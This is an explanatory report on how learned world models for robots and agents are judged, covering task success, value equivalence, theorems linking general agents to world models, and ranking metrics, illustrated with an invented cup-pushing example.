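# Judging world models: task success, physical fidelity, counterfactuals and compression

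## What a world model is and what "it works" can mean

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given the actions of an agent such as a robot, a car or a game-playing program. Engineers build world models because gathering real experience is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. People disagree about what makes one world model better than another, partly because they use the models for different jobs.

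Textbooks describe an agent and its environment as interacting in a loop. The environment's state at any moment consists of every object in it, with its position and velocity. The agent receives only an observation of that state, such as a camera image, and takes an action, which changes the state and leads to a new observation. A policy is the rule for choosing the agent's next action from what the agent has observed. A reward is a number that scores a step, for instance 1 if a cup reached its target and 0 if it did not. The return is the total reward over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish.

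Since the same policy can do well on one attempt and badly on the next, researchers compare policies by expected return. For a policy $\pi$ in the real environment this is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less (at $\gamma = 1$ the sum is the plain total). A world model offers a way to estimate $J(\pi)$ without touching the real environment. Start from one real observation, let the policy pick an action, take the model's prediction as the next observation, and repeat. The resulting sequence of predicted steps is a rollout, and the average return over many rollouts is the predicted return, $\hat{J}(\pi)$. Nothing guarantees that $\hat{J}(\pi)$ is close to $J(\pi)$. Many world models also output no reward at all, so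 that a separate program has to look at the rollout and score it, which adds another place for errors to enter.

### From mental models to video simulators

The idea of a world model is older than AI. In 1943, the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of external reality in its head and tries out alternatives on it before acting. According to Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, the AI program SHRDLU used a handcrafted model in the late 1960s to answer questions about blocks on a table. Handcrafted models did not scale to realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on them, remarking that "the world is its own best model". Model-based control and reinforcement learning (learning from reward by trial and error) continued to use a narrower kind of model, which predicts the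 next state and reward for each action so that the agent can plan. Richard Sutton's Dyna architecture, from 1990, combined acting, learning the model and planning with it in a single loop.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) made the phrase "world model" prominent in this tradition. It described an agent with three parts. A vision network compressed each video frame into a short list of numbers (32 of them for a car-racing game). A memory network took the current list, the action and its own internal memory, and output a probability distribution over the next list. A controller used information from both networks to choose steering, acceleration and braking. It had 867 parameters, compared with more than four million in the other two parts. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision and memory networks on 10,000 episodes of random driving without showing them any reward, then used an evolutionary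 algorithm to tune the controller for a high score. When the controller used only the vision network, the car wobbled and averaged 632 points over 100 trials. Adding the memory network raised the average to 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game.

The car in that experiment drove in the real game, and the controller only read the memory network's internal state and never ran the model forward. For a second game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's own rollouts, which they called a "dream", and then moved it to the actual game. They expected this to succeed if the model was "sufficiently accurate for its purpose". In the conference version of the work, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), they add that they made the dream noisier than the model's own predictions to help keep the controller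 from exploiting the model's errors.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, trace how the term then spread. Researchers began to apply it to models that predict future video, whether or not any agent uses the prediction. Once such models could respond to actions step by step, it was natural to query them as if they were the environment. Other researchers trained latent predictors, which forecast an abstract internal code instead of an image, and others used video models to generate robot training data. Yu and colleagues think much of this shift happened because video is plentiful, while recordings of different actions taken from the same starting point, with rewards attached, are rare.

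Several kinds of world model exist by 2026. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an explorable world frame by frame in response to a user's commands. V-JEPA 2 predicts in latent space, and robots have used it to plan. Nvidia's GR00T 2, released in November 2026, predicts future frames and robot actions together. *世界模型变天了*, a Chinese trade-press survey of November 2026 releases by 钛媒体, describes how Tesla uses world models to score new driving policies before they reach the road.

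World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts this variety by output. A renderer outputs observations, usually pixels for human eyes, and visual fidelity is what matters most. A simulator outputs state: geometry and dynamics that a person or a program can inspect and compute with, and that have to respect physical law. A planner outputs actions, given an observation and a goal. Genie 3 counts as a renderer under this scheme. World Labs regards simulators as the most consequential kind and holds that nobody can trust a renderer's output to train a robot. (The company's own product, Marble, generates 3D environments with meshes that a physics engine can use, so the ranking suits its business.)

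The scheme is useful, but its terms differ from the ones used here. From here on, a generative simulator is a world model that generates what an agent would observe, often as video, and replaces the real environment. World Labs would call many such models renderers. Some of the systems it calls planners are not world models as defined above, because a policy that maps a camera image directly to an arm movement predicts nothing about the environment.

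### Six uses

World models that produce the same kind of output can have different uses. Yu and colleagues distinguish six, and "it works" means something different for each.

| Use | What people do with the model | What "it works" means |
|---|---|---|
| Generating video | Watch the output | The video looks real and fits the request |
| Evaluating policies | Run finished policies inside the model | The model's scores agree with real scores, or at least put the policies in the right order |
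| Planning | Compare possible actions before taking one | The actions that come out on top succeed in reality |
| Training policies | Improve a policy by trial and error inside the model | The improved policy earns a higher return in reality |
| Producing synthetic data | Add generated episodes to a training set | A learner does better with the extra data than without it, on the same training budget |
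| Learning representations | Pass the model's internal features to another system | The features hold what that system needs for prediction and control |

Success in one row is weak evidence of success in another. Ha and Schmidhuber's racing result belongs in the last row because it shows that the memory network's features helped a controller drive, but not whether a long rollout of that network would resemble a real race. Their fireball experiment belongs under training policies and depends far more on the rollouts. People reading robotics papers today can also mistake one kind of success for another. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, points out that a world model may help a policy only by improving the policy's features, even when its rollouts are unreliable. A compact latent model may also raise success rates without producing any image that a person could look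 at.

Policy evaluation has some of the clearest results so far. *WorldGym* presents a video model that takes a first frame from a real robot and generates what the robot's camera would see as a policy acts. A vision-language model (a network that reads both images and text) then judges whether the task succeeded. Success rates inside the video model correlated highly with success rates on real robots. This correlation is useful for picking the better of two policies, but less useful for estimating the actual failure rate, since a model that overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points would still show a perfect correlation. *GigaWorld-1* compares seven video world models on more than 324,000 simulated rollouts, each paired with a real robot's execution. The quality of an evaluator depended most on whether long rollouts stayed consistent and faithful to the robot's actions, and less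 on short-term visual realism.

Training a policy inside the model is more demanding than using the model to evaluate one. A model used for evaluation only has to be accurate for the policies it is given, whereas a training algorithm keeps changing the policy and can move it into situations where nobody has checked the model.

### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

The two basic tests of a model's predictions, open-loop and closed-loop, can give very different results. In an open-loop test, the model receives a real recorded history and predicts what comes next, and the tester compares the prediction with the recording. In a closed-loop test, a policy acts on the model's own predictions, so a small error in one predicted frame changes the policy's next action, which changes the next prediction, and so on. Yu and colleagues observe that many world models look strong in open-loop tests but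 degrade sharply in closed-loop ones.

*WorldGym* and Reka's *WorldModelGym* both work closed-loop. *WorldModelGym* is a benchmark that runs a real environment and a world model side by side, for example on Acrobot, a standard control task. The policy always acts on the model's prediction of the next step. From time to time the model receives real observations again, and the benchmark records how much of the accumulated gap disappears. Reka supplies a fixed policy, which has to be competent because a random policy ignores its observations and would earn the same returns however bad the model's predictions were.

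Robotics researchers often use "closed-loop" differently, to mean running a policy in the environment itself and counting its successes. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way in a survey of 160 benchmarks. Of these, 113 count a policy's successes in an environment, 43 score predictions or generated video without executing anything, and only 4 turn a model's predictions into executed actions. Only 11 benchmarks explicitly compare policies that use a world model with policies that do not. Jena and colleagues conclude that researchers can't yet tell whether world models make better robots, and these counts support that conclusion.

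### Who stands where

This report uses "we only care if it works" as its own shorthand for the position that a world model should be judged only by the real-world success of the agents that use it. The closest published statement of this position is in Yang (2026), *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*. Yang wants agents to do most of their learning inside a world model in fields where real trials are expensive, such as robotics or laboratory science. For an agent trained this way, Yang argues, "zero-shot performance in the real world" (performance without any further practice) is the "gold standard metric". The reasoning is that the purpose of training is good real-world performance, and every other measure is a guess about it.

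Yang qualifies this position, though. In the same passage, Yang concedes that an end-to-end score gives little insight into why a model fails, and calls for separate measures of the physical and functional validity of the model's parts. The claim also applies only to models used to train an agent.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) instead defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing power, and puts understanding ahead of prediction. Understanding here means identifying a system's hidden state, its causal structure, and the uncertainties that matter when someone intervenes. Prediction serves mainly to test and refine that understanding. The paper's best argument concerns rare events. Physical systems change over time, and the failures that matter most for safety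 may never appear in the training data. A model that has only learned which futures usually follow has no basis for predicting them. This is a reason to want understanding, but it doesn't yet provide a way to measure it.

Yu and colleagues reject a single score for all purposes. They consider video quality a fair test of a model offered as a video generator, but want evidence about actions, outcomes and policies for one offered for controlling robots. They rank the kinds of evidence from visual plausibility up to better decisions, and object to papers that measure how good the video looks and then claim that the model is useful for control. Like Yang, they treat better real decisions as the most direct evidence that a model is useful for training policies. They add that final success also depends on the reward model, the training algorithm and the data, so it is hard to credit the world model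 alone.

Developers also disagree about how to judge world models. 虎嗅网's *世界模型六小龙论坛* (2026) reports on a July 2026 forum of six Chinese world-model companies, where Tao Dacheng complained that most computing power goes into making the world look right and too little into making actions succeed. He proposed testing in three levels, first for coherent video, then for correct causes, and then for reliable robot action. Another speaker, Zhu Zheng, cared most about success rates on real robots, while Wang Hao wanted tests of counterfactual prediction, memory and speed. In November Baidu published criteria that made causality and responsiveness to actions entry requirements, but 钛媒体 notes that the only evidence that Baidu's model meets them comes from Baidu. 智东西's *智源推出物理AI全维度评测体系，四大榜单公布* (2026) reports that later that month the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence tested 16 video world models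 on 1,113 questions. The best, Kling 4.0, scored 53.32, and the academy found weaknesses in physical and causal understanding across the field.

Everyone in this debate agrees that a model needs more than sharp video to guide a robot. They disagree about how to judge a model when its task success doesn't match its understanding, which does seem to happen. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for text-based agents, describes a benchmark called Task2Quiz that scores task success separately from the agent's answers to questions about its environment. As tasks got harder, success fell sharply while the question scores stayed fairly stable. The survey takes this as proof that agents can complete tasks without understanding the world. The pattern better fits the reverse case, in which agents still knew their surroundings but failed anyway, though on either reading one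 score is a poor substitute for the other.

### A cup and two pushes

An invented example illustrates these differences. A robot has to push a cup to a target, and it can push gently or hard. A gentle push succeeds with probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 1 if it does. A hard push succeeds with probability 0.2 but earns 1.2 if it does, because it is faster. A failed push earns nothing. Each episode is a single push, so discounting doesn't matter.

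Two world models were trained on the same log, which contains only gentle pushes. Model A produces sharp video and predicts that gentle and hard pushes are equally likely to succeed. Model B produces blurry video and predicts that hard pushes usually fail.

| Push | In the training log? | Reward for success | True probability of success | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
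| Gentle | Yes | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Hard | No | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The log contains no hard pushes, so Model B's figure for the hard push must come from something else, such as an assumption in the model's design about how cups slide and tip. Anyone who checks the two models against the log will prefer Model A, which has the sharper video and the more accurate success rate for gentle pushes. Model A's one mistake won't show up in this check because it concerns a push that the robot never tried.

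## The case for judging a model only by its use

Every world model gets some things wrong, because no program can represent the whole world, so builders need a way to tell which errors matter. The best case for judging models only by their use is that an error matters when it leads somebody to make a worse decision. If the robot only ever pushes gently, Model A's mistake about hard pushes doesn't affect the robot's decisions. Sharp video doesn't show which errors matter, and neither does a physics test by itself, since a physical error may or may not change what a robot does. On this view, tests of video quality or physics are worth running only insofar as good scores go along with good decisions, and when they don't, builders should judge the model by the decisions.

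*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) assumes a mild form of this view, that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment. *What Should a Robot Dream About?*, an essay by a doctoral student who trains such models for robots, adds an engineering reason. Some planners query their model about 10,000 times before each movement, so generating a video of every candidate future is impractical. The essay recommends predicting "at the resolution of decisions" instead of the resolution of the camera.

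### Friedman's argument and the used car

The best-known defence of this attitude comes from economics. Critics had complained that real business owners don't calculate costs and revenues the way economic theory assumes. Milton Friedman replied in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that the purpose of a theory is to predict things nobody has observed yet, so economists should test it by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions.

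Friedman gives the example of an expert billiard player. A theory can predict the player's shots well by assuming that he measures every angle and solves the equations of motion in his head. He doesn't do this, but he plays as if he did. Friedman went further and claimed that important theories usually have false assumptions, because a theory that explains a lot with few assumptions has to ignore almost everything about the situation.

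Friedman also concluded, though people often forget it, that a theory has to come with a statement of the circumstances in which it works. So even on his view, anyone who claims that a theory works has to specify what it works for. For example, the textbook formula for a falling body assumes a vacuum, and it works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather.

Other philosophers and economists also attacked the argument. Ernest Nagel pointed out that "unrealistic" has more than one meaning. Every description is unrealistic in the sense that it leaves things out, but this doesn't show that false statements are harmless. A world model that ignores the colour of a table is unrealistic in a different way from one in which cups float. Paul Samuelson observed that a theory's assumptions are among its consequences, so a theory with false assumptions makes some false predictions.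 A user who ignores this is betting that those predictions will never be needed.

Daniel Hausman's objection, from 1992, is the most relevant to world models. Suppose a buyer wants a used car that drives well. By Friedman's reasoning, the buyer should take it for a drive and has no reason to look under the hood. Real buyers do look, because a test drive covers a few roads on one afternoon and the car will have to cope with many others. A cracked hose is evidence about trips that nobody has taken yet. (Robert Lucas made a related point in 1976 about economic forecasts that break down when governments change their policies.)

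Hausman's objection does not refute Friedman's claim that use is the goal. The buyer still only wants a car that drives well. But past success is only one kind of evidence about future use, and it is weak evidence when future conditions differ from past ones. People who say they only care whether a world model works often treat wanting a model that works as the same thing as judging it only by its past success.

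### Adequacy for a purpose

Climate scientists already know that their models are false in many respects, so asking whether a model is true doesn't help them. In *Confirmation and Adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling* (2009), Wendy Parker, a philosopher who studies climate models, proposed that they instead test whether a model is adequate for a stated purpose, such as projecting the change in global average temperature to within a given margin. A model can be adequate for that purpose but useless for predicting rainfall in one valley.

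Parker developed the account in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020), arguing that a model has to suit its user, the method of use and the circumstances as well as the thing it represents. A flawless simulation that takes a week to run is inadequate for a robot that has to move within a tenth of a second. Parker also distinguishes a model that served its purpose on one occasion from a model that would very likely serve it across a whole type of occasion. A successful robot demonstration shows only that the model worked once, but anyone who wants to deploy the robot needs evidence that the model would very likely keep working in similar conditions. That evidence can include facts about how the model represents its target, so judging a model by its use can still involve examining the model itself.

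This is probably the most defensible form of the position. It keeps use as the standard and accepts any evidence that bears on use. But it requires someone to state the model's purpose before testing starts, which developers of general-purpose world models are often reluctant to do.

### Value equivalence

Reinforcement learning has a precise version of the idea. The value of a policy $\pi$ in a state $s$, written $v_\pi(s)$, is the expected return of an agent that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$. Running the same policy inside a world model gives a value too, $\tilde{v}_\pi(s)$. The model is value-equivalent to the real environment for a set of policies $\Pi$ if

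$$\tilde{v}_\pi(s) = v_\pi(s) \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi \text{ in } \Pi.$$

Nothing in this definition mentions images, objects or physical laws.

The idea first appeared in a stricter form. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared models by their Bellman updates. A Bellman update takes a guess $v$ about how good each state is and improves it by looking one step ahead:

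$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, v(s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state. Two models count as equivalent if they produce the same updates for every policy in a chosen set and every guess in another chosen set. The larger these sets are, the fewer models qualify. Once they cover all policies and all guesses, only the true model is left. In a finite environment, one policy per action and as many independent guesses as there are states are enough to single out the true model.

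The definition above, which requires only correct values, comes from *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021). It is more permissive, and many models can satisfy it even when $\Pi$ contains every policy.

Suppose the state consists of the position of the cup and the pattern of shadows on the wall. The shadows never affect the cup or the reward, so the value of every policy depends on the cup alone. Such a model can freeze the shadows, scramble them or leave them out without changing any policy's value. Grimm and colleagues proved that whenever part of the state is irrelevant in this way, their looser definition admits models that the strict one excludes.

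They also found that a model can be wrong about things that do matter, if its errors cancel. In Four Rooms, a small grid world, they trained a model to be value-equivalent for all policies and then ran the model's best policy inside it. The agent made many diagonal moves, which the real grid forbids, so the model would fail a physics test. But they proved that the best policy in any model that is value-equivalent for all deterministic policies (those that never choose at random) is also the best policy in the real environment, so planning with the diagonal moves does no harm.

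In their 2020 experiments, Grimm and colleagues collected data by acting at random, then trained some models to predict the next state as accurately as possible and others to be value-equivalent. The value-equivalent models led to better policies in Four Rooms, in a ball-catching game and in balancing a pole on a cart. The advantage was largest when the models had the least capacity, since a model trained to predict everything uses some of its capacity on details that don't affect any decision. However, these are small problems with one reward each, which suits the method.

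This idea succeeded in MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019. MuZero reached state-of-the-art play in Go, chess and dozens of Atari games by planning with a learned model. The model takes an internal representation and an action and predicts rewards, values and good next moves. DeepMind never trained it to reconstruct the board or the screen.

MuZero fits the theory only loosely. Grimm and colleagues showed, after some simplification, that reducing MuZero's training error also reduces a value-equivalence error, but only for the policy MuZero currently follows. Their guarantee about planning requires value equivalence for every deterministic policy. When they also trained the model to predict the values of MuZero's stored past policies, the median score across 57 Atari games improved a little. This is modest evidence that the size of the policy set matters in practice.

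### The cup again

The cup example is small enough to check by hand. The value of a push is its probability of success times its reward.

| Push | True value | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Hard | 0.24 | 1.08 | 0.36 |

If the only permitted policy is to push gently, Model A is exactly value-equivalent to reality, while Model B undervalues the gentle push by 0.1. Judged strictly by use, Model A is better, despite its absurd predictions about hard pushes.

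Once hard pushes are allowed, Model A is no longer value-equivalent. It predicts a return of 1.08 for the hard push, so a robot that plans with it will push hard, but the robot will get only 0.24. This difference of 0.84 is the exploitability gap, the return a model predicts for a policy optimised inside it minus the return the policy really gets. Model B isn't value-equivalent either, since both of its predicted returns are wrong. But they are in the right order, so a robot that plans with it pushes gently and gets 0.90. Exact value equivalence for all the available policies is therefore sufficient for good decisions but not necessary.

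A model can also predict one policy's value correctly by accident. For example, a policy that pushes hard with probability 5/11 and gently otherwise has a true value of 0.6. Model B predicts exactly 0.6, but only because its errors on gentle and hard pushes cancel out. A tester who tried only this policy would report no errors in Model B.

Whether a model works depends on the task as well as the policies. Suppose a customer is in a hurry, and a successful hard push now earns 3 instead of 1.2. The hard push's true value rises to 0.6, so the gentle push is still better. But Model B now values the hard push at 0.9 and the gentle one at 0.8, so a robot using it makes the wrong choice. If the reward goes above 4.5, the hard push really is better and both models recommend it. So Model A, Model B, both or neither can work, depending on which pushes the robot may make and what the customer pays for.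 Nobody can check a claim that a world model works without knowing which policies and tasks it covers.

### What general success requires

The last example suggests how success and accuracy might be connected, since being right about enough different tasks requires information about the world. A robot that chooses correctly at every possible reward has to switch to hard pushes at a reward of exactly 4.5, which is the ratio of the two true probabilities, 0.9 and 0.2. Somebody who watched the robot could work out that ratio from its choices alone.

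Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this thought into a theorem. They were answering Brooks's view that an agent can do without a model. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action, and never change over time.
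- The agent can get from any state to any other, although it may take many attempts.
- The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- Somebody can give the agent goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals is the goal's depth, $n$.
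- For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent succeeds with at least $1-\delta$ times the probability of the best possible agent. The number $\delta$ bounds the agent's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best.

The conclusion is that an observer can approximately recover the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent goals and watching what it does first. This requires no assumptions about how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

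The cup can show how, if the robot is able to put the cup back and push again as often as it likes. The observer wants to know how often a hard push succeeds (the answer is 0.2) and offers the robot a choice between two ways of succeeding:

1. Start with a gentle push. Then make ten hard pushes, of which at most $k$ succeed.
2. Start with a hard push. Then make ten more hard pushes, of which more than $k$ succeed.

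The robot's opening push shows which option it is pursuing. After that, every hard push succeeds with probability 0.2 whatever the robot does, so it can't influence the count and can only improve its chances by picking the likelier option at the start.

| $k$ | Chance of at most $k$ successes | Chance of more than $k$ | Best opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 | Hard |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Hard |
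| 2 | 0.68 | 0.32 | Gentle |

The observer raises $k$ one step at a time until the robot changes its first push. This happens at $k = 2$, so the estimate is two successes out of ten, or 0.2. The robot generally switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the number of pushes times the true probability. More pushes give a finer estimate. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole transition function.

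An imperfect robot blurs the picture. If $\delta$ is 0.4, the robot may settle for an option that is only 60% as likely to succeed as the better one. At $k = 1$ the chances are 0.38 and 0.62, which just satisfies this, so the robot might switch early and the estimate might come out as 0.1. Richens and colleagues proved that the error is never larger than

$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

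where $P$ is the true transition probability and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05 for the hard push, a robot with $\delta = 0.1$ has to be competent at goals of depth 144. A much worse robot, which succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, would need depth 1,281. The error shrinks with the square root of the depth, so halving it takes about four times as many sub-goals. Still, even an agent that usually fails must encode accurate probabilities if it keeps its modest success rate up over long enough goals.

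The theorem does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues considered agents whose goals must be met immediately after their first action. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to achieve the goal. A robot with one push to get the cup onto the target should push gently whether the probabilities of success for a gentle push and the alternative are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.50. Their proof uses the extreme case of an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the effects are, so an observer can't put any bound on a transition probability by watching the agent. The original cup task takes one step, so a robot could do it perfectly while knowing very little.

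The experiments tested the recovery method on small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. For agents trained on 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of depth 10 to 0.031 with goals of depth 600. For agents trained on only 500 steps, deeper goals hardly helped, and the error stayed above 0.15. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence, so it is encouraging that the method still worked on average. But each agent chose its actions by planning with an explicit learned model. The experiment shows that the method can recover such a model without access to it, but does not show how well the method would work on an agent built without one.

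Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed two of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem still holds for agents that sometimes act at random, as long as $\delta$ is below one half. The limit is one half because a robot that tosses a coin to choose its opening push always does at least half as well as the best robot, and its choices reveal nothing. The theorem also holds for agents that can't see the full state, which, taken literally, includes a robot whose camera is broken. Cifuentes explains that this is possible because the goals refer to the true state of the world and there is no penalty for taking a long time. After its opening move, the blind robot can push at random and will eventually make all the required pushes without detecting that it has, so it only needs to know which option is more likely. If the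 goals were stated in terms of what the robot observes, it would no longer need to know the underlying world, and if there were a time penalty, the theorem might be false. Real robots have cameras and deadlines, so this extension gives less support to claims about them than the paper's title suggests.

### Robustness and causal models

An earlier theorem concerns agents that face changes in their environment instead of their goals. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) represent an environment as a network of variables with arrows from causes to effects, and a distribution shift as an outside intervention on some of those variables, such as fixing one at a certain value or moving it by a constant amount. They proved that, in all but a few finely tuned cases, if an agent makes optimal decisions under every mixture of such shifts, an observer can recover the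 whole causal network behind the outcomes that matter to the agent's goal.

The method resembles the one with the pushes. The observer mixes two shifts, gradually changes the proportions and notes where the agent's decision changes. These points determine the probabilities in the network. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the recovered probabilities are slightly off, with an error that grows in proportion to the agent's regret, and weak causal links may be left out. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under these shifts.

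Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received a new treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep judging their risks well, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. The theorem's main restriction is that it covers only decisions that don't change the environment, such as a diagnosis or a forecast. It doesn't cover a robot pushing a cup, although Richens and Everitt expect the proof can be extended.

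Coping with new environments takes more knowledge than coping with new goals. If a state includes a room's temperature and its thermometer reading, which always change together, an agent can pursue any goal in that room by predicting the two jointly, without knowing which drives the other. But if somebody then holds the thermometer in a warm hand, an agent that thinks the reading drives the temperature will conclude that the room has heated up. Richens and colleagues make the general point that their own theorem doesn't require an agent to know the causal relation between two things that change at the same moment, while the 2024 theorem does.

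### How far success and accuracy meet

These theorems are compatible with value equivalence because they concern a wider range of tasks. A planner can do perfectly with a model full of impossible diagonal moves if those moves are harmless for one particular reward, but a general agent needs the true transition probabilities because it must handle many tasks. If a new reward is given for entering one particular square, the value of a policy depends on how often it really gets there, so errors about that square can make the model's value estimates wrong. A model that gave every policy its correct value under every such reward would need the right transition probabilities everywhere. Success on a wider range of tasks therefore requires a more accurate model, while a model built for a single task can be inaccurate in any way that doesn't affect that task.

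That reconciliation is real but loose. The essay *What Should a Robot Dream About?* argues that people cite the 2025 theorem for too much, since an agent can contain a world model that is far from accurate enough to plan new behaviour with. The error bound supports this, especially for rare events. Suppose a hard push shatters the cup once in a thousand times. For an agent with $\delta = 0.1$ and goals of depth 144, the bound permits an error of about 0.004, four times the probability of shattering, so an agent that treats shattering as impossible is still well within the bound.

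Small errors also compound when predictions are chained together. If a job takes 20 steps and each succeeds with probability 0.90, a model that estimates 0.95 is off by only 0.05 at each step. But it predicts a 36% chance that the whole job will succeed, when the true chance is 12%.

The theorem also doesn't apply directly to the world models that companies build. It shows that the agent's policy contains knowledge of the world, but not that the simulator in which engineers trained it does, because the agent might have learned how the world behaves from later practice on real hardware. As Richens and colleagues stress, the theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its knowledge to plan. And it applies only to agents that are competent at long sequences of sub-goals, including contrived ones about counting failed pushes. Nobody tests robots on goals like these, so a robot that succeeds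 at twenty household tasks may have learned only how to do those tasks, rather than an accurate model of the household.

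## How task success is measured, and what the score mixes together

Researchers mostly measure task success in one of four ways. They let an agent plan inside the world model and act in the real environment, they rank finished policies inside the model and compare that ranking with the one from the real environment, they convert generated video into robot movements, or they train a policy on generated data. In all four, the score also depends on other programs that run alongside the world model. The "real" environment is often a conventional physics simulator, such as LIBERO or RoboTwin, two collections of simulated robot-arm tasks.

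### Planning in the model, acting in the environment

In a planning test, a planner starts from the agent's current observation and proposes many sequences of actions. The world model predicts the outcome of each sequence, and a scoring rule compares each predicted outcome with the goal. The agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new observation and plans again. Testers count how often the agent reaches the goal.

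Yu and colleagues list V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel among the models tested this way. Both predict latent codes, and their planners look for actions whose predicted code is close to the goal's code. The stable-worldmodel benchmark also scores models by planning success. Reka objects that this score excludes video generators that output only pixels, because the planner needs a cost it can compute from the model's internal states. Reka also notes that the score mixes the model's accuracy with the planner's tendency to find action sequences that look good only because the model is wrong about them.

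*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes video generators in task-success tests by putting every model into the same planning loop and adding a translator. The translator turns a planned action into whatever input the model accepts, such as a text prompt, a camera path or a low-level command. A base policy proposes plans, the model generates what the agent would see, and a second program uses the generated views to pick the best plan. The four tasks, all in simulators, are recognising a partly hidden object, navigating to the spot where a photograph was taken, answering questions about a building, and moving objects with a robot arm.

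The natural measure here is policy lift, the improvement in real return that comes from using the model:

$$\text{Lift} = J(\hat{\pi}) - J(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ is the policy obtained with the world model and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the policy without it. In object recognition, a vision-language model alone succeeded 50.3% of the time, and adding a world model raised this to between 55.4% and 64.8%. In navigation, the best world model raised success from 35.4% to 46.5%. With the robot arm, the success rate was 46.5% with the best world model and 44.5% without one, a difference of four successes in 200 attempts that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between a gripper and an object is much harder to predict than a change of viewpoint.

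### Ranking finished policies

*WorldGym* and a 2025 study by Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team both test a world model as a policy evaluator. Both compare each finished policy's true return $J$ with its predicted return $\hat{J}$ inside the world model. The Gemini Robotics study, which used the video model Veo as its simulator, covered both ordinary and unfamiliar scenes, and also used the simulator to look for unsafe behaviour.

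Correlation is the usual way to compare the two lists of returns. Yu and colleagues set out three other measures for a set of $n$ policies. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order:

$$\text{PRA} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \mathbf{1}\Big[\big(\hat{J}(\pi_i) - \hat{J}(\pi_j)\big)\big(J(\pi_i) - J(\pi_j)\big) > 0\Big]$$

The bracket counts 1 when the predicted difference and the true difference have the same sign, and 0 otherwise.

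Mean maximum rank violation measures how far out of order the policies are:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j:\, J(\pi_i) > J(\pi_j)} \big[\widehat{\text{rank}}(\pi_i) - \widehat{\text{rank}}(\pi_j)\big]_+$$

The policy predicted to be best has rank 1, and $[x]_+$ means $x$ if $x$ is positive and zero otherwise. For each policy, the formula takes the truly worse policy that the model ranks furthest above it and counts how many places separate the two. It then averages these counts.

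Suppose a model ranks four policies and misplaces one. If it puts the best policy last, a user who trusts it will pick the second best. If it puts the worst policy first, the user will pick the worst. Either way, three of the six pairs are in the wrong order, so pairwise ranking accuracy is 0.5. The mean maximum rank violation is 0.75 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, which better reflects the harm to the user. But this metric counts places and ignores returns, so it penalises swapping two nearly equal policies as much as swapping two neighbours whose returns are far apart.

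Full-horizon value error is the average gap between predicted and true return over whole episodes:

$$\text{FVE} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\hat{J}(\pi_i) - J(\pi_i)\right|$$

The cup example compares two policies, always pushing gently and always pushing hard. Their true returns are 0.90 and 0.24. Model A predicts 0.90 and 1.08, and Model B predicts 0.80 and 0.36.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
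|---|---|---|
| Pairwise ranking accuracy | 0 | 1 |
| Mean maximum rank violation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Full-horizon value error | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Lift over a robot that always pushes gently | −0.66 | 0 |
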